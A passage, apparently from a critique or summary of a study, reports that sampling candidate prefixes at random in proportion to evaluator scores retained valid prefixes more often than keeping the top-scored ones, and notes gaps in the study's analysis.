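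The study does not compare score errors on the chosen prefixes with errors on held-out ones, which would test that explanation directly. It varies difficulty and budget but not length alone, so it cannot show how much of the loss comes from making more choices.

Sampling prefixes at random, with higher-scored ones more likely to be drawn, kept a valid candidate more often than keeping the highest-scored ones in every setting, by up to 11.8 points. On the unfamiliar level-5 problems, the most random of the three sampling methods worked best, gaining 11.2 points. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, that method makes the highest-scored candidate at most about 11% more likely to be drawn than the lowest. Keeping 8 of 64 candidates almost at random therefore retained a valid prefix more often than keeping the 8 that the evaluator ranked highest.
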